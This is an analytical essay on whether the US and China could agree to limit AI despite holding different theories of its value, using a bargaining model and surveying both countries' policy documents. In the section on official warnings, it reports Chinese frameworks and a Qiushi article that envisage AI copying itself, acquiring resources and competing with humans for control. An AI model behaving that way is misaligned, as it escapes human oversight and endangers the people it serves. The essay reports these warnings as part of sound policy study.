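# Arms Control for AI When Countries Disagree About What AI Is Worth

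## Arms control as a bargain, and three things the parties might need to share

Arms control is cooperation between rival states to limit their weapons or other military activity. The best-known cases are the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, but Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 agreements since 1713, including the Treaty of Versailles and the Biological Weapons Convention. That makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

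Rival states have recently begun to discuss limiting artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China have a dialogue on the subject, which the White House describes as being about "superintelligence" (Liu and Widder, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, 2026). Researchers have also worked out what a treaty might contain. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement among the NATO states and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which two leading powers stop building more capable systems and continue only their safety research. Both are restraint agreements, in which states limit developing, deploying or using a capability.

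Such a deal normally needs verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers verification tools. Its threat model includes states that spend billions of dollars to get around them, because the benefits of a violation may appear very large. How large they appear depends on how much a government thinks AI is worth, and the two governments that matter most may disagree about that.

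### Two theories of what makes AI valuable

A government's theory of AI value is its working belief about what makes AI valuable, to whom, and how soon. The prize is whatever advantage the government expects from being ahead in AI.

One theory holds that AI's main value lies in the most capable models, known as frontier models, which take very large amounts of computing power to build. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. A further milestone is superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people in nearly all cognitive work. On this theory, the first state to get there may gain a lead that others cannot undo, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage.

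The other theory treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine, that has uses in almost every industry and gets most of its value from them. On this theory, diffusion, the spread of the technology across an economy, matters most. A country with the second-best model and many factories using it could do better than a country with the best model and few factories using it.

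Analysts tend to attach the frontier theory to the United States and the diffusion theory to China. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the United States as "obsessed" with the race to AGI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in one year, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI firms, planned to spend just over $53 billion over three years. It also says Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and wide adoption. These labels are rough, because DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI, and some of the sharpest criticism of the frontier theory comes from American institutions. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no clear finish line and points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

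### Why enemies limit arms at all

The modern case for arms control dates from around 1960. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). Both sides want to avoid an unwanted war, spend less on the competition, run fewer risks in it, and keep a war small if one comes. The fundamental postulate of arms control, according to Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, is that hostile states almost always share important military interests. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things, but it was surprising to find a common interest in military policy, where most people had seen the worst of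 the conflict.

Schelling wrote in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), an essay first published in 1960, that the common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith", and he suspected that two sides would understand each other better if they admitted their distrust. Part of the interest is financial, since two states that each add the same number of missiles may both have paid to end up where they started. Each side keeps to a deal because it expects the other to abstain only as long as it does. Schelling's example was the pause in nuclear testing then under way, which had no signed document and no rights of inspection. Each government gave up improvements to its weapons, and each would probably have resumed testing if the other had. For the pause to work, Washington and Moscow each had only to prefer a world in which neither tested to a world in which both did, even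 if they disagreed about what a test was worth.

Jervis considers the serious objection that some wars start because nobody deterred an aggressor, and that a state facing an aggressor may need the weapons that arms control would have it give up. He answers that intense conflict reduces the parties' common interests but does not eliminate them. For example, the belligerents of the Second World War fought almost without limit but still did not use poison gas on one another.

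Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so rarely agree to limit arming, which is widespread and expensive. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output, some $2.7 trillion, on its militaries in 2016. States arm to improve their bargaining position in disputes, so in principle they could negotiate the settlement that arming would have produced and keep the money. Even a state that insists on superiority has reason to make such a deal, since it should want that superiority at the lowest price. Coe and Vaynman attribute the rarity of these deals mainly to the transparency–security trade-off, meaning that inspections that prove compliance may also reveal secrets useful to the inspecting side. Their explanation does not involve differences over what the weapons are worth.

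### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) formalizes the reasoning about losses for the case of war. Two states dispute a good that they can divide. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, in which case the winner takes the whole good and both states suffer losses. Because a split would avoid those losses, there should be splits that both states prefer to fighting. These splits form the bargaining range.

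Suppose side A would win a fight with probability 0.6, fighting costs each side 10, and both value the whole good at 100. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A, so A accepts any share above 0.5. It is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B, so B needs at least 0.3 and will concede up to 0.7. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both sides better off than fighting.

If A instead values the good at 1,000 while B still values it at 100, fighting is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 10 = 590 to A, the same as a share of 0.59. A's minimum rises from 0.5 to 0.59 and B's limit stays at 0.7, so the range narrows by about half but does not disappear. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning, *c* is the cost of fighting to each side, and *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>B</sub> are the two valuations, the range runs from *p* − *c*/*v*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*/*v*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is *c*/*v*<sub>A</sub> +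 *c*/*v*<sub>B</sub>, which is above zero whenever fighting costs anything.

| A's value | B's value | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 550 | 550 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The bargaining range narrows when a side values the good highly, because a fixed cost of fighting is then small by comparison. Disagreement itself does not narrow it. Two states that both value the good at 1,000 agree completely but have the narrowest range of all. If one values it at 1,000 and the other at 100, the range is about three times as wide as it would be if both valued it at the average, 550. If Washington sees a decisive prize in frontier AI and Beijing does not, persuading Beijing to share the American view would narrow the range.

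The same arithmetic applies to an arms race as to a war, since Coe and Vaynman treat an arms race as another costly way of pursuing a dispute. For AI, the contest would be an unrestrained race. A's 0.6 is then its chance of coming out ahead, and the cost is what each side spends on the race plus any harm it suffers from racing.

The example holds the cost at 10 however much the good is worth, but a race in AI might destroy the good itself. In Gan's illustrative numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent if both countries race and 10 per cent if both pause. Before monitoring costs, each country gains 1.5 units from a mutual pause, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk and 0.6 from money saved. The gain from lower risk grows with the value of the good, since a state that expects more from AI has more to lose. Adding a probability *q* that the contest destroys the good widens the range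 by exactly *q*, assuming that a deal removes this risk and that both sides believe the estimate. At *q* = 0.1, two states that each value the good at 1,000 have a range of 0.12 instead of 0.02. The risk does not make a deal more attractive to a state that dismisses it. A more valuable good also increases the temptation to cheat, which is a problem for the design of inspections.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions. The states must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, although if both are optimistic about winning, they may not see the range of settlements they would both prefer to war. They must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. And the good in dispute must be divisible.

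Divisibility is most doubtful under the frontier theory. If superintelligence gives lasting dominance to whoever has it first, it is hard to see how states could divide it. Fearon doubts that indivisible goods explain many wars, because states can usually add money or concessions on other subjects to the deal, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. He concedes that leaders often cannot do these things in practice. In 1870, for example, nobody proposed that two princes alternate on the Spanish throne. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even when the good cannot be divided. In the cases he examines, bargaining may fail because of a commitment problem, in which power shifts so far and so fast that a state cannot be relied on to keep today's terms. This seems closer than indivisibility to the danger the frontier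 theory describes. The limits in a treaty are also easier to divide than the prize. Finke's cap on computing power can be set at any level, and he expects the parties to raise it in steps.

### What "sharing a model of the prize" could mean

A bargaining range makes a deal possible but does not guarantee one. People who say the parties to an AI agreement must first share a model of the prize could mean any of three requirements.

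They could mean that both governments must place the same value on it. The worked example suggests that a range can exist without equal values, but writers on AI treaties tend to assume them. Finke supposes that the signatories hold similar beliefs about the economic benefits of unrestricted development, namely a large and lasting rise in growth. Gan's equations allow each country a different value for strategic control, but he sets both at 4 in his worked example and says that no evidence guides the number. These simplifications are reasonable, but they leave open whether a deal would survive without them. Gan's equations could at least be used to test this with unequal values.

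Second, the parties need to agree on what the deal limits and what counts as a breach. Vaynman argues that written rules are useful to rivals because they define what the cooperation covers and help each side see when the other has reneged. Two governments could agree on this while disagreeing about nearly everything else. One that fears losing control of superintelligence and one that fears mass unemployment could sign the same cap on computing power, provided they count chips and training runs the same way.

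Finke argues that the parties to such a treaty must agree on why they have a cap before they can judge when it is safe to relax it. The possible reasons he lists include autonomous AI systems, military uses, engineered pandemics and unemployment. A government worried about controlling AI would wait for progress in safety research, while one worried about jobs might be ready much sooner or much later. So parties that agree only on the treaty's text may be able to start it but not end it in an orderly way, unless they set a date or procedure in advance.

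The last thing the parties might need to share is knowledge of how each values the prize, even if they disagree about its value. This may matter because, as Fearon argues, a state has private information about its own resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. In the earlier example, this can prevent a deal. Suppose B values the good at 100 and makes a single offer without knowing whether A values it at 100 or 1,000. If B offers A a share of 0.59, A accepts in either case and B keeps 41. If B offers 0.50, an A that values the good at 100 accepts and B keeps 50, but an A that values it at 1,000 fights and B expects 30. The lower offer therefore gives B a higher expected payoff if B thinks it more than 55 per cent likely that A values the good at 100. If B makes that offer and A values the good at 1,000, they fight, even though both would have accepted any share for A between 0.59 and 0.70.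 A cannot prevent this by announcing that it values the good at 1,000, because an A that valued it at 100 would say the same to get the better offer.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that when a government looks too eager for arms control, the other side may demand concessions in an unrelated dispute in exchange, so governments have reason to hide how much they want a deal.

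Rivals may be able to sign an agreement without knowing what the other side thinks. Vaynman's main argument is nearly that uncertainty helps. A government that is certain its adversary means to cheat signs nothing, but one that is unsure of its adversary's incentives has reason to try cooperating, as long as the agreement includes intrusive monitoring. She thinks this uncertainty probably helped produce the 1987 treaty in which Washington and Moscow gave up their intermediate-range missiles. The uncertainty she describes is about the other side's incentives to break a deal. Those incentives include more than the value it places on the prize, but that value is a large part of them.

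Two governments can meet any one of these requirements and fail the others. They might place the same high value on frontier AI but be unable to agree on how to define a training run. Or they might know that they hold opposite theories and still settle on a text within months. The remaining question is which of the three a restraint agreement on AI needs.

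## What Chinese policy documents say AI is for

Most of the evidence that China holds the diffusion theory comes from public planning documents. These show in detail what Beijing tells its officials to do with AI, but they are weaker evidence of what China's leaders think AI is worth, partly because of who writes them and for whom.

### Who issues the plans and whom they bind

The State Council, the executive branch of the Chinese government, issues the main national policies on AI. Its "opinions" are instructions to provincial governments and central ministries, which then write more detailed plans for their own territory or sector. These policies affect companies indirectly, through subsidies and procurement. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management writes in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20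 per cent discount for domestic products when officials compare bids, and that energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips.

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts Five-Year Plans among China's most authoritative policy documents because they shape budgets, regulators' agendas and officials' incentives. The Communist Party's Central Committee issues recommendations for each plan, and the government turns them into a full plan, which is released at the legislature's annual session in March.

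A leader's instructions to officials need not reveal everything the leader believes. A government that expected superintelligence soon might still tell provincial governors to put AI into factories, because governors can do that and most of them cannot build frontier models. The drafters also know that foreign governments will read the text. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University points out in the DigiChina forum that Chinese clean-energy plans tend to promise too little. China added about 950 gigawatts of solar capacity in the last five years, far more than the plan for that period called for. So a modest line about a technology in a Five-Year Plan does not rule out a very large effort later.

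### The 2017 plan

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) has elements of both theories. Its goals were for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the size of the core AI industry, which was to grow from more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030.

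Some of the language is consistent with the frontier theory. The State Council wrote of building a "first-mover advantage" and occupying the "commanding heights of AI technology". It asked researchers for combined human–machine systems whose learning and thinking would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". But it did not describe a point at which being first would settle the competition, and most of the tasks it assigned were applications in factories, farms, courts, hospitals and care for the elderly. It expected AI to drive growth, improve public services in an ageing society and help maintain social stability.

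### The "AI+" policy

Eight years later, the emphasis on applications was much stronger. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, published in August 2025, cover six fields.

| Field | What the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, faster discovery, quicker passage from research to products |
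| Industry | AI in design, testing, production and operations; smart farm machinery; firms built around AI from the start |
| Consumption | AI phones and computers, connected cars, household robots, wearable devices |
| People's livelihoods | Retraining, virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, support for elderly and disabled people |
| Governance | City management, disaster warning, public security, control of cyberspace, environmental monitoring |
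| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, the United Nations as the main forum for AI governance |

The main numerical target is a "penetration rate" for smart terminals (devices such as AI phones and robots) and intelligent agents (software that carries out tasks for its user). The rate should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The State Council does not say what the rate is a percentage of, so it is hard to tell what would count as meeting the target. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage, an "intelligent economy and smart society". These goals all concern the use of AI, and none requires a Chinese model to be the best in the world.

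The State Council also wants Chinese developers to publish models, tools and datasets for anyone to use. It encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work and to recognise such work as an achievement for academic staff. Internationally, it wants AI treated as "an international public good that benefits humanity".

A government that expected one model to bring a decisive advantage would have a strong reason not to give its models away. Chan (2026) makes this argument in *Does China care about AGI?* and says that a policy shift towards closed models would be a sign that Beijing had begun to race. Openness is useful but inconclusive evidence that Beijing is not racing, because firms also have commercial reasons to release their models. Sun argues that a firm short of computing power may benefit from giving away its model and competing on efficiency. Martin Chorzempa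 of the Peterson Institute notes in the same DigiChina forum that the latest Five-Year Plan leaves firms such as Alibaba free to become more closed.

The "AI+" Opinions call for new model architectures and for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, but never mention AGI. The State Council lists both goals after the six fields, as "basic support capabilities", so the document treats frontier research as a way to supply the applications.

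The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same text. It argues that Beijing sees frontier breakthroughs and wide use as supporting each other, and that the State Council in effect made applied AGI a national benchmark by basing its targets on agents and large models. The first point is fair, and it means the two theories should not be treated as exclusive. The second uses the term "AGI" very loosely, because few people would apply it to a phone assistant that books train tickets, which would presumably count towards the 90 per cent target.

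Ministries have since turned the policy into plans for their own sectors. The manufacturing plan is available in English as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its targets for 2027 include putting three to five general-purpose large models into deep use in manufacturing, and producing 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets and 500 typical applications. In September 2026 the industry ministry published a similar plan for software. According to Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026), the goal is to have AI coding tools in more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028.

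The policy also gained higher-level backing in October 2026, when the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly called for its full implementation, as Yicai's *中共中央、国务院：全面实施“人工智能+”行动* (2026) reports. They named connected cars, AI phones and humanoid robots among the uses to speed up.

### A half-sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, came out in March 2026. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. Yet Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls its tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Both can be right because AI appears throughout the plan, but usually as an input to something else. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* says the 2021 plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one is about putting it to productive use.

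The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, translated into English by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, calls for practical uses of AI. In energy, AI is to help regulate the power grid and forecast the output of new energy sources. In education, it is to provide learning companions, assisted teaching and personal tutoring. The plan also uses competitive language, but the advantages it aims to seize come from using AI: "strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

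The passage that has attracted the most attention abroad follows the planners' list of technologies to encourage, such as AI agents and robots. It reads 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*". EUCLERA's version adds "actively", which is not in the Chinese. The disputed term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online forum post, takes the first meaning and calls the passage concerning, but notes that it fills less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

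Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, prefers the second meaning. She argues in the DigiChina forum that the Chinese term describes how many uses a tool has, whereas American definitions of AGI usually refer to human-like intelligence. Chan thinks most official texts use the term in this weaker sense. He cites, for example, measures that the Beijing city government issued in 2023, which use the term but offer the same support for computing, data and applications that any AI policy would.

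William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET disagree. In an interview with Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, they explain that Pei Wang, a colleague of the researcher who popularised "AGI" in English, proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. They report that their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. Yet CSET's translator used "general purpose AI" in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Zhu, who heads a state-backed institute devoted to the subject. In GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the translation depends on context.

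Other official texts suggest that the two meanings are close. After the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, used the term in 2023, the Party newspaper *People's Daily* contrasted it with AI that does only one task. Chan cites this for the weaker reading, but the passage he quotes also equates the term with "strong AI" and describes a system that generalises as a person does, which is close to an ordinary definition of AGI. In January 2026 the same newspaper published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about superintelligence between Peng, one of its commentators, and Zeng, a leading AI safety researcher. Peng began with people's enthusiasm for 通用人工智能 before turning to superintelligence, so in that conversation the term seems to mean the milestone before superintelligence.

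We can therefore conclude less from the translation than either camp suggests, because neither version of the half-sentence hints that AGI is near or that the first country to build it would gain a lasting lead.

The passage shows that Beijing considers general AI a legitimate aim. Researchers and local officials can now cite a national plan when they ask for money. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the passage the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But the 2017 plan had already included the same Chinese term in a list of research topics, and English translators rendered it as "common AI". Trivium also reads "explore" as a sign that Beijing is not yet convinced that larger models are the only way to more general AI.

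A half-sentence with no budget, date or responsible agency attached cannot show how much the leadership expects to gain from AGI. Costigan adds that the Government Work Report, in which the premier sets priorities for the coming year, does not mention AGI, which suggests that Beijing sees it as a longer-term goal.

The Chinese government's actions can supplement its policy documents as evidence. Chan argued in February 2026 that a government racing to AGI would have imported as many advanced American chips as it could and taken over the data centres of its large technology firms. Beijing had instead limited chip imports to protect its own chip industry, and it had not taken over the data centres. These actions are better evidence than a disputed phrase, though chip shortages may explain some of the emphasis on applications. The evidence could also go out of date quickly, since the Five-Year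 Plan requires feasibility studies for very large computing clusters.

The Party theory journal Hongqi Wengao published a plainer statement of the diffusion theory in June 2026. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), Yang Jianlei describes AI as a general-purpose technology (通用目的技术) and a new kind of "production tool" in the Marxist sense. He warns that treating AI as a mysterious form of life could lead to strategic misjudgement. He also argues that global competition is moving from the size of models to their use in industry, where China's many factories and ample electricity give it an advantage. The essay is not policy, and Yang has an obvious reason to favour a contest that China is well placed to win. But it shows that the theory has been argued explicitly in China, not just inferred by foreign analysts from adoption targets.

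### What the civilian plans leave out

These documents come from the civilian side of the government, and the more recent ones discuss military uses less. In 2017 the State Council devoted a section of its AI plan to "military-civilian integration". It wanted AI to support command decisions, military simulation and defence equipment, and civilian and military researchers to exchange technology. The "AI+" Opinions of 2025 mention national security only briefly, under governance, and do not mention the armed forces. The Five-Year Plan covers defence separately from AI.

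The military has its own programme, which Chinese writers call "intelligentised" warfare. In civilian policy, "intelligentisation" means spreading AI through a field such as farming, but in military writing it means the stage of modernisation that follows mechanisation and "informatisation", the linking of forces through sensors and networks. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces in his report to the 2022 Party Congress.

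Military writers have also considered AGI, and *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* presents an article on the subject from the armed forces' newspaper. The same post discusses the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who in 2025 found little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI. He acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector, and neither can anyone who relies on civilian plans.

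Much of the military programme is also diffusion, since it spreads AI through command posts, drones and logistics. But a general may value a short lead much more than an economic planner does. Factories that adopt a technology two years late can catch up, but a war may be over by then. China's leaders could therefore hold the diffusion theory about the economy and something closer to the frontier theory about war. An American negotiator who looked only at the "AI+" targets would probably underestimate how much China values AI.

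### Official warnings about losing control

China's economic plans give little sign that Beijing believes an AI race could end in catastrophe, a belief that would give it more reason to make a deal. The "AI+" Opinions list opaque models, false outputs and biased algorithms as dangers. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that the only specific dangers mentioned in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) concludes that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

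Safety documents go much further. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes two frameworks published under China's internet regulator. The first, in September 2024, said it could not be ruled out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The second, a year later, added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

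China's industry minister said in March 2026 that AI must remain under people's control. In July, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that governments should promptly improve their measures against loss of control, according to *习言道｜人工智能向何处去？* (Yuan, 2026).

"Loss of control" does not always refer to the same danger. Chinese guidelines for AI agents, issued in May 2026, list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. They require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and they leave final decisions to the user. This is a product safety problem, very different from an AI that seeks power. Negotiators who wrote "loss of control" into a treaty would need to specify which of the two they meant.

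Other warnings concern who has the technology. According to The Straits Times, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He listed six principal risks, including one to the security of China's political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). A government worried about American hacking tools has reason both to want limits on them and to build its own. Beijing rejected American calls to slow AI development at about the same time.

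*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article does not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. But it uses the idea of an intelligence explosion, which is central to the American belief in a race to AGI, to describe a danger. Beijing could come to share Washington's fear of superintelligence without sharing its hopes of winning a decisive prize.

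## What American policy says AI is for, and how deep the difference runs

The belief that the first country to build superintelligence will win a decisive prize is more common among American AI companies than in American government policy. Since 2025 the White House has mostly described winning as holding the largest share of the world's AI market. The previous administration cared more about where companies trained frontier models. American AI companies now want a slower pace than the White House does. An American negotiator could therefore arrive with any of several theories of what AI is worth.

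### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration set out its AI policy in *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025). Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, then his special adviser for AI; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race. Unlike the space race, the AI race they described had no stated finish line. They expected the country with the "largest AI ecosystem" to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country could have the largest ecosystem, meaning the chips, models and applications that others build on, without having the best model. The plan compares AI to the "general-purpose technologies of the past" and does not use the words "AGI" or "superintelligence".

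Much of *America's AI Action Plan* concerns adoption, and most of that material could also have appeared in a Chinese plan. The White House said the main bottleneck was "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations and in fields such as healthcare. It proposed centres where companies could try out AI tools quickly if they shared the results, and projects to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. It also wanted federal agencies to give language models to all employees who could use them. In its official summary of the plan, the White House wrote that it is "the uses of technology" that create growth and jobs.

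Other passages fit the frontier theory better. The White House wanted the United States to have the most powerful AI systems and make the next research breakthroughs. It asked intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects. It also wanted frontier models tested for whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, because adversaries were likely to have similar capabilities "in the near future". That reason assumes rivals would soon catch up, which is inconsistent with expecting the leader to gain a lasting advantage.

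The plan is more openly competitive than China's "AI+" policy, in which the State Council calls AI an international public good. The White House wanted to deny advanced chips to adversaries and to export the "full stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to friendly countries so that they would not come to depend on Chinese technology. It also wanted the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively, a subject that recent Chinese civilian plans barely mention.

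People outside government were no clearer about the goal of the AI race. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) found that the race's promoters variously described the goal as research breakthroughs, control of technical standards, and AGI or superintelligence.

### Why Washington restricts chips and why it sells them

The Biden administration's last major export rule, in January 2025, was closer to the frontier theory. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries. Companies with the broadest permission to build data centres abroad had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in those countries, and could put no more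 than 7 per cent in any other single country. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with models trained using 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

The Trump administration abandoned this framework. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios complained that it had prevented exports and put partners such as India in a "supposed second tier". Sacks said its drafters had treated diffusion as a "dirty word", although diffusion "is how technology companies win". According to MeriTalk, he would count it as winning if American technology made up 80 per cent of the world's computing power in five years. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House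 adviser on AI, as saying that "the metric is market share".

Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) found that American leaders agreed on the need to win the race but were deeply split over chip sales. Selling chips to China is part of winning if the goal is market share, but if the goal is to have the most advanced AI, the same sale gives a rival the main ingredient it lacks.

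In January 2026 the government compromised on selling advanced AI chips to China, having previously presumed that it would refuse licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider each application for Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents. A seller had to show that exports would not delay American orders, and that shipments of the chip to China would total no more than half of those to American customers. The bureau said these conditions would help ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, also made an argument about market share, saying that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

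### Company leaders and the argument over pace

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has stated the frontier theory most plainly. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called AI probably "the most powerful and strategic technology in history". They expected it to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027, and thought the incoming administration could win a "historic advantage" through faster development and strong export controls.

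Anthropic has kept to this position. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the American frontier in early 2025, Amodei wrote that export controls had become "even more existentially important" (quoted in ChinaTalk). Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a paper about the competition in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in both building and using AI.

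Sacks has rejected the central assumption of this theory. In a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued that the leading models performed about equally well and that companies kept overtaking one another, the opposite of the predicted "rapid take-off" in which the leading model improves itself and leaves all others behind. He added that this could change, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

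His argument was reasonable in August 2025, but it is weaker now. Evenly matched companies are not strong evidence against a take-off that would begin only once AI can do most of the work of building its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that by November 2026 Amodei was proposing a legal "speed limit" on that process and Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version to itself. Sacks has also not given up the idea of a race between models. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that in June 2026 he warned that the United States could lose a lead of six to nine months through overregulation. A lead that short would matter much more in a race to superintelligence than in a contest to sell chips and software over decades.

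Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, with the support of the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still expected incredible benefits, but argued that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers build and test their systems. He also still believed that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. So the frontier theory can support a slowdown as well as a race, since people who think superintelligence is close have the most reason to fear building it badly.

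The White House's advisers objected. Sacks, who had left his post but was still advising the president, said that the companies should slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he preferred product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, to a system of government approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that he had already dismissed Amodei's ideas as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

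Restraint might not be easier if fewer people believed in a decisive prize. Amodei believes in something close to one and wants limits, while Sacks doubts it and opposes limits because he sees little danger and worries about losing a market.

### Comparing like with like

The usual claim that America focuses on advancing frontier AI while China focuses on spreading its use often compares American companies with Chinese officials. The contrast looks different when we compare the two governments with each other, and likewise the two countries' companies.

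| | Signs of the frontier theory | Signs of the diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Limits on chip exports; wants the most powerful systems | Adoption at home; exports; market share |
| US companies | Vast data centres; predictions of AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners | Smaller open models from Google and OpenAI |
| Chinese government | Plans to "explore" general AI; interest in very large computing clusters | "AI+" targets for industry, public services and consumer devices |
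| Chinese companies | Leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI | Efficient open models; AI phones, cars and robots |

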